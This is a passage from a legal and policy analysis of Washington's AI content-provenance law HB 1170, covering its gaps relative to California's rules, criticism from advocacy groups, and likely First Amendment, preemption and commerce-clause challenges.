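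Washington's law adds very little work for a company that makes an ordinary image generator. Consumer Reports predicted that national companies would face no new obligations, and it was right apart from these gaps.

### A provider that complies only in Washington

Now suppose Heron's maker does the minimum for Washington. It attaches a C2PA record that identifies Heron, and relies on public software to read it. In California it would still lack several things:

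- A verification tool. Public C2PA software might do, but only if it meets California's rules on links, access by other software and personal information, and if Heron's interface clearly directs users to it.
- Required facts in the record, including Heron's version number and whether it created or altered the picture. These would be easy to add.
- A durable mark. Websites can delete a C2PA record, so it would be hard to call the record alone "extraordinarily difficult to remove" when Heron could also use a watermark.
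- Marks on more edits. Filters are on Washington's list of minor modifications but not on California's. California also clearly requires a mark when a user removes the word "Not" from a sign reading "Not safe for swimming", an edit that Washington's definition may miss.
- Notices to licensees, and a procedure for dealing with those that disable the marks.

California has no general exclusion for business-to-business uses, so an advertising agency's video could need a mark there even though Washington exempts it. If Heron's maker also runs a public music generator with 40,000 users, California's act covers that too.

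The tool and the watermark would cost the most. A company that decided to omit them in Washington would still have to build or license them to stay in California, and would then have little reason to withhold them from Washington users.

### Consumer Reports' criticisms and the case for a narrower law

Consumer Reports called HB 1170 only "a good start" in a letter sent two days before the House technology committee rewrote the bill in January 2026. It complained mainly that the bill did not require platforms to show people the hidden information, so viewers would have to find the right company's detection tool themselves. It urged legislators to consider rules like those in California's AB 853.

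In one of the letter's examples, a person reportedly lost $690,000 after seeing a deepfake of Elon Musk endorse an investment. A notice beside the video might have made that person hesitate. The final law didn't add a duty for platforms, and it dropped the detection tool that the letter had treated as inadequate on its own.

Consumer Reports also thought the licensing terms were too weak. The bill required licensees to preserve a system's ability to add marks, but the organisation wanted the contracts to require licensees to add them. The Senate instead deleted the licensing rules and excluded business-to-business licensing from the act. An app company that uses another company's image model could therefore avoid the duty if a court decides that the app company didn't produce the system. The letter had warned about this loophole.

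A third complaint was that the exemption for games, television, streaming, film and interactive experiences was "overbroad". The House partly addressed this by removing television, streaming and film. But legislators kept "interactive experiences", added online shopping, and didn't adopt the suggestion to limit the exemption to material not generated by users. California has since narrowed its own exemption to video games without user-generated content.

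The letter's request for stronger protection of personal data in the detection tool became moot when the Senate removed the tool. Its request for a unique identifier on each piece of content was not met, because the final law has no list of required facts.

Tom Kemp, who helped draft SB 942, had made the case for a limited law when he testified for HB 1170 a year earlier. In *State of Washington Looks to Make AI More Transparent*, Kemp (2025) argued that the bill wouldn't stifle startups because it covered only providers with more than a million users. The bill also didn't prescribe a technology, and it wrote into law promises that the largest companies had already made.

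The argument about startups is strongest for the detection tool. A student with 300 users can do little harm by not having one, and building or finding a suitable tool takes time. The argument is weaker for metadata, because free software can add it.

California's experience gives some support to Kemp's point about technology. Its legislators had to rewrite detailed rules within weeks of the rules taking effect, and they wrote in SB 1000 that provenance technology "is still developing". Washington's shorter law can accommodate a new kind of mark without an amendment, but it gives companies less guidance on what to embed.

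Neither argument is a good reason to drop the licensing rules. A large provider can often mark a picture on its own servers before a licensee receives it, which costs a small app company nothing. The lack of a platform duty is easier to defend as a matter of timing, because platforms can't display marks until files carry them, and California added its platform rules a year after SB 942. Until Washington adds similar rules, what its residents see will depend on whether platforms apply California's rules outside California.

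## Free speech objections and federal preemption

A company that objected to HB 1170 could ask a federal court to block it, arguing that the marking requirement violates the First Amendment, that federal law displaces the act, or that one state may not regulate pictures made all over the world. The free speech argument is the most serious. Nobody appears to have sued over the act by early December 2026, but companies often sue shortly before a law takes effect, and Washington's attorney general can't enforce this one until February 2027.

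### Is a hidden mark forced speech?

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organisation, has made the fullest constitutional case against the bill. Its published statements date from early 2025 and concern the original bill, which required a detection tool and listed facts that every hidden mark had to contain. FIRE lawyer John Coleman also testified against later versions, most recently four days before a Senate committee replaced the text. These objections all address earlier versions of the bill, so some no longer apply to the law as enacted.

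FIRE argues that pictures people make with AI are protected speech and that requiring a mark on them compels speech. It says courts apply heightened scrutiny to such requirements, so the state needs more than a sensible reason for them. FIRE also argues that HB 1170 would fail that scrutiny because it covers AI media in general instead of a specific harm.

The claim that the First Amendment protects AI-generated pictures is hard to dispute. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) compares AI to the printing press and the camera, and a cartoon of a senator is still protected if software drew it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked a California law on deceptive election media at the request of a satirist who makes AI parodies of politicians. Washington's best reply is that HB 1170 doesn't forbid or delay any picture.

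The claim about compulsion is harder to assess. Coleman told legislators that the government cannot make artists disclose their use of AI, just as it cannot make a painter disclose whether the model was a person or a mannequin. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* extends the point to "even just metadata". According to the Washington State Legislature, an opponent at the February 2026 Senate hearing said that the bill, unlike a nutrition label, would put the government's message "inside user speech".

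Coleman's comparison puts the duty on the wrong party. HB 1170 applies to the company that makes the AI tool, not the person who uses it, so it is closer to a rule that paint manufacturers add a tracer to their paint than to a rule for painters. The maker of Heron, the hypothetical chatbot, has to mark Heron's pictures as Heron's, but the state can't require it to include anything that identifies the user. The act also doesn't stop users from removing the mark. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), by contrast, New Hampshire had prosecuted a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his number plate, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the driver. An opponent would answer, correctly, that Washington requires the maker to make the mark hard to remove, which makes the user's freedom to remove it less useful.

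The state's other possible argument, that a mark nobody sees isn't speech, is weak. The data has to let a user assess where the content came from, so the mark conveys information. Companies' free speech rights cover statements of fact. A court would probably accept that the act compels Heron's maker to speak, and the case would then depend on how strictly the court reviewed the law.

### Zauderer, NIFLA and X Corp.

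*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), a guide for legislators, describes the three standards courts use to judge laws that compel speech.

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
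| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate information about his own services.

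In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) limited that rule. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients about services the state offered, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice wasn't limited to the clinics' own services and abortion is hardly an "uncontroversial" topic. California also required unlicensed centres to state in their advertising that they had no licence. The Court found this notice unduly burdensome, so it failed even if *Zauderer* applied. The Court noted that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would need 29 more words from the government, in as many as 13 languages.

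FIRE relies most on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Washington. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation, harassment and three other kinds of content, and what they did about them. A company that left out required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. The court held that the reports were probably not commercial speech, because they would convey a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the requirement would survive it.

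The decision was narrower than FIRE's description of it as a ruling that the California law was probably unconstitutional. X Corp. didn't appeal over the duty to post its terms of service, and the court left open whether the state could require enforcement reports that didn't mention the contested categories. The court also said that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech. The case is therefore a strong precedent for opponents of HB 1170 only if a mark on AI-generated content is more like an opinion about hate speech than like terms of service.

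### Two rulings from 2026

The closest ruling about AI is *X.AI v. Bonta*, from March 2026. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on 12 topics, including its sources and whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked for an order blocking the law while its suit continued, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people decide whether to use a model or "rely on information produced by" it.

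Bernal thought the required facts might well meet the *Zauderer* standard, but chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later, once there was more evidence on whether the summaries help consumers. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his ruling, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* summarises a brief opposing xAI, which argues that the court should give governments substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

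The Ninth Circuit did rule on 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws, in a case that has nothing to do with AI but may matter more for HB 1170. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court divided the required disclosures:

- A company's emissions from its own operations and from the energy it buys: commercial speech. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and let the requirement stand.
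- Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties: not commercial speech. The requirement probably fails strict scrutiny.
- Reports on a company's climate-related financial risks: also subject to strict scrutiny, because they require predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. This requirement probably fails too.

The ruling decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the suit continues, and either side may ask the full court to rehear the appeal (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

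### Which standard would apply to HB 1170

Under the climate court's reasoning, a provenance mark is like a company's report of its own emissions. It records something the company's own system did, which the company knows for certain when it makes the file. Heron's maker doesn't have to collect data from anybody else, predict anything, take a side, or label the picture false or harmful. A mark is also clearly a disclosure about how a product works, and Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are less wary of those than of disclosures that undercut a company's own message.

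The harder issue is whether the mark is commercial speech. Courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. A mark refers to a product, but it isn't an advertisement, and few companies sell more pictures by adding one. The person who needs the mark usually isn't a customer either. Someone who sees the burning ferry online isn't buying anything from the company whose generator added the smoke. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit warned against calling a disclosure commercial merely because it might influence consumers. It said that logic would let a state make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations.

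Washington has a decent answer. The same opinion accepts that warnings on retail products are commercial speech, and a mark comes attached to a product that Heron's maker supplies, often for a fee. Bernal's phrase about relying on what a model produces applies as well to viewers as to subscribers. FIRE accepts that the government may require some factual labels, such as the country of origin on meat, and a provenance mark is nearly the same kind of label for a picture. Pictures are expressive and meat is not, and FIRE would say that this difference decides the case. The difference would matter more if the label changed what the picture conveyed. The judge in *Kohls* objected that the required disclaimer would fill the whole screen of a parody video, whereas a hidden mark doesn't change what viewers see.

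Intermediate scrutiny therefore seems the most likely standard. *Zauderer* is possible. The Ninth Circuit has refused to apply it to warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the cancer risk, but it is not controversial that Heron made a particular picture. Still, a state lawyer would be unwise to count on *Zauderer* after Bernal's decision.

HB 1170 comes closest to making a company express an opinion when a user edits a photograph. Heron's maker may have to decide whether cropping out a knife significantly changes the picture's "meaning", and a mark then implies that it did. A company could object that the state is making it interpret other people's pictures. But the act lets it mark every edited file, and the data can record only that Heron edited the photograph.

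### Is the law aimed at a specific harm?

FIRE's strongest premise is its last, that the 2025 bill was "not aimed at any specific problem at all". This criticism applies more to the enacted text than to the House's version, because the Senate deleted legislative findings that provenance data would help "to reduce risks of misinformation".

A state can still explain its purpose in court, but it needs evidence. In the climate case, the court rejected California's claimed interest in preventing misleading speech because the record didn't show that companies' statements about climate change were routinely misleading. Washington's legislative record consists largely of short summaries of testimony about deepfakes, fraud and damaged reputations. The state's lawyers would have to add studies of how often synthetic images deceive people and whether marking them helps.

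Washington would also have to show that the act directly advances its purpose. FIRE predicts that people who want to deceive will strip the marks or use tools that don't add them, and that their fakes will seem more genuine because they are unmarked. The experiments on unlabelled headlines give this some support. Washington could reply that a law doesn't have to catch every forger to be constitutional, and that many misleading pictures come from people who never think about metadata. But the Senate made this reply harder when it removed the detection tool and the visible label, because that change reduced the number of people the marks are likely to reach as well as the burden on speech.

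The state has a stronger argument that the law is no more extensive than necessary. The duty applies only to the most popular consumer systems and only where marking is commercially and technically reasonable, and the mark takes up no space in the picture. FIRE would still ask why a birthday card needs a mark. The practical reason is that software can't predict which pictures will later fool somebody. A law limited to deceptive pictures would make Heron's maker judge the content of each one, which raises worse free speech problems than a rule that treats all pictures alike. Limiting the law to systems that can produce realistic content would avoid most of that difficulty, as California's failed 2024 bill shows, and a judge might ask why Washington didn't do so.

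The act would probably fail strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit treated voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative to the climate disclosures, and several large AI companies were marking pictures before any state required it. FIRE also tells legislators to try existing fraud and defamation laws first, an argument that a court applying strict scrutiny would take seriously. The act has a better than even chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny if the state prepares its evidence carefully.

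A company might also argue that the act is too vague to obey. xAI made this argument about AB 2013, which doesn't define "high-level summary" or "dataset", and Bernal rejected it for the time being. He said that a standard isn't vague just because it lacks a list of factors, and that xAI couldn't base its challenge on hypothetical systems. The act's phrase "commercially and technically reasonable" would probably survive for the same reasons. A company with a million users worldwide but fewer in Washington would have a better chance if it challenged the unclear user count.

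None of these objections applies to the notice that government agencies must give about their chatbots. The First Amendment limits what a state can make private speakers say, but a state can tell its own agencies what to say.

### What it takes to displace a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption, and it can happen in three ways. Congress can pass a statute that expressly overrides state laws on a subject. It can regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. Or a state law can conflict with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make it.

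No federal statute sets general rules for marking AI-generated images, so HB 1170 has no obvious federal rule to conflict with. A company might argue that the law is preempted by section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what others post. X Corp. made that argument against California's reporting law. The trial court rejected it because the law punished missing reports rather than decisions about content, and the appeals court didn't rule on it. HB 1170 likewise penalises a missing mark regardless of what the picture shows.

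An executive order can't preempt state law the way a federal statute can. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, not to a president's instructions to officials. Before *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had directed state courts to follow an international court's judgment about foreign prisoners. Texas refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president's memorandum didn't bind the state. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that federal officials' enforcement priorities don't displace state law either.

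### The executive order of December 2025

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a single, light national standard. It directs federal agencies to oppose state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, but it doesn't invalidate any of them.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the U.S. attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026. The order gave the task force no new legal grounds for those challenges. To stop HB 1170, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the act violates the Constitution or an existing federal law, just as a company challenging the act would.

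The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a review identifying burdensome state laws, including those that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. An opponent could describe HB 1170 that way. The review was due on 11 March 2026, the day the Washington House gave the bill its final approval and 13 days before Ferguson signed it. The review was to cover existing laws, so if finished on time it would not have named HB 1170, but Commerce could add it later. A listing wouldn't suspend the act, but it could cost Washington some federal broadband funds, which the order tells the department to withhold from states with listed laws, as far as federal law allows.

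Two other instructions could matter more in the long run. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, although it is doubtful that Congress gave the agency that power. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". A watermark does alter an image's pixels, but it would be odd to call the image deceptive because it carries an accurate record of where it came from.

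### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could preempt HB 1170, and in 2026 members of both parties proposed overriding at least some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

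That draft bill might not preempt HB 1170. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes its three-year freeze as covering state laws "related to AI development". HB 1170 regulates the files that a finished system gives to its users, and a company can add a C2PA record to those files without changing the model. But a company whose watermark is built into the model could argue that the state is regulating how it develops AI. That argument might succeed because "related to" is broad.

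A Senate draft from September looks like a greater threat to HB 1170. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Its wording and exceptions would determine how much of HB 1170 it displaced. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but thought they might not agree quickly.

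Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. HB 1170 takes effect four weeks after the present Congress ends. The Washington House rejected an amendment that would have ended the marking duty once Congress legislated on provenance, but a federal statute that overrides state marking laws would still override HB 1170.

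### One state's rule for pictures made everywhere

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it. Opponents could argue that HB 1170 unduly burdens it. If Heron's maker builds one marking system to satisfy Washington, that system will probably embed marks in pictures made in Ohio and Tokyo too.

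In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, almost all of which farmers raise in other states, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' suit. HB 1170 treats local and outside companies alike, and it adds little burden for a provider that already marks its output for California and Europe.

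The act's one weakness here is that section 2(1) requires provenance data in "any" picture that a covered provider's system creates, without mentioning where the user is. Read literally, it requires Heron's maker to mark a picture that someone in Ohio generates and never sends to anyone in Washington. A state has much less authority over a transaction wholly outside its borders than over goods sold inside them. A court could avoid the problem by reading the duty as limited to content with some connection to Washington, and the attorney general would have little reason to sue over anything else.
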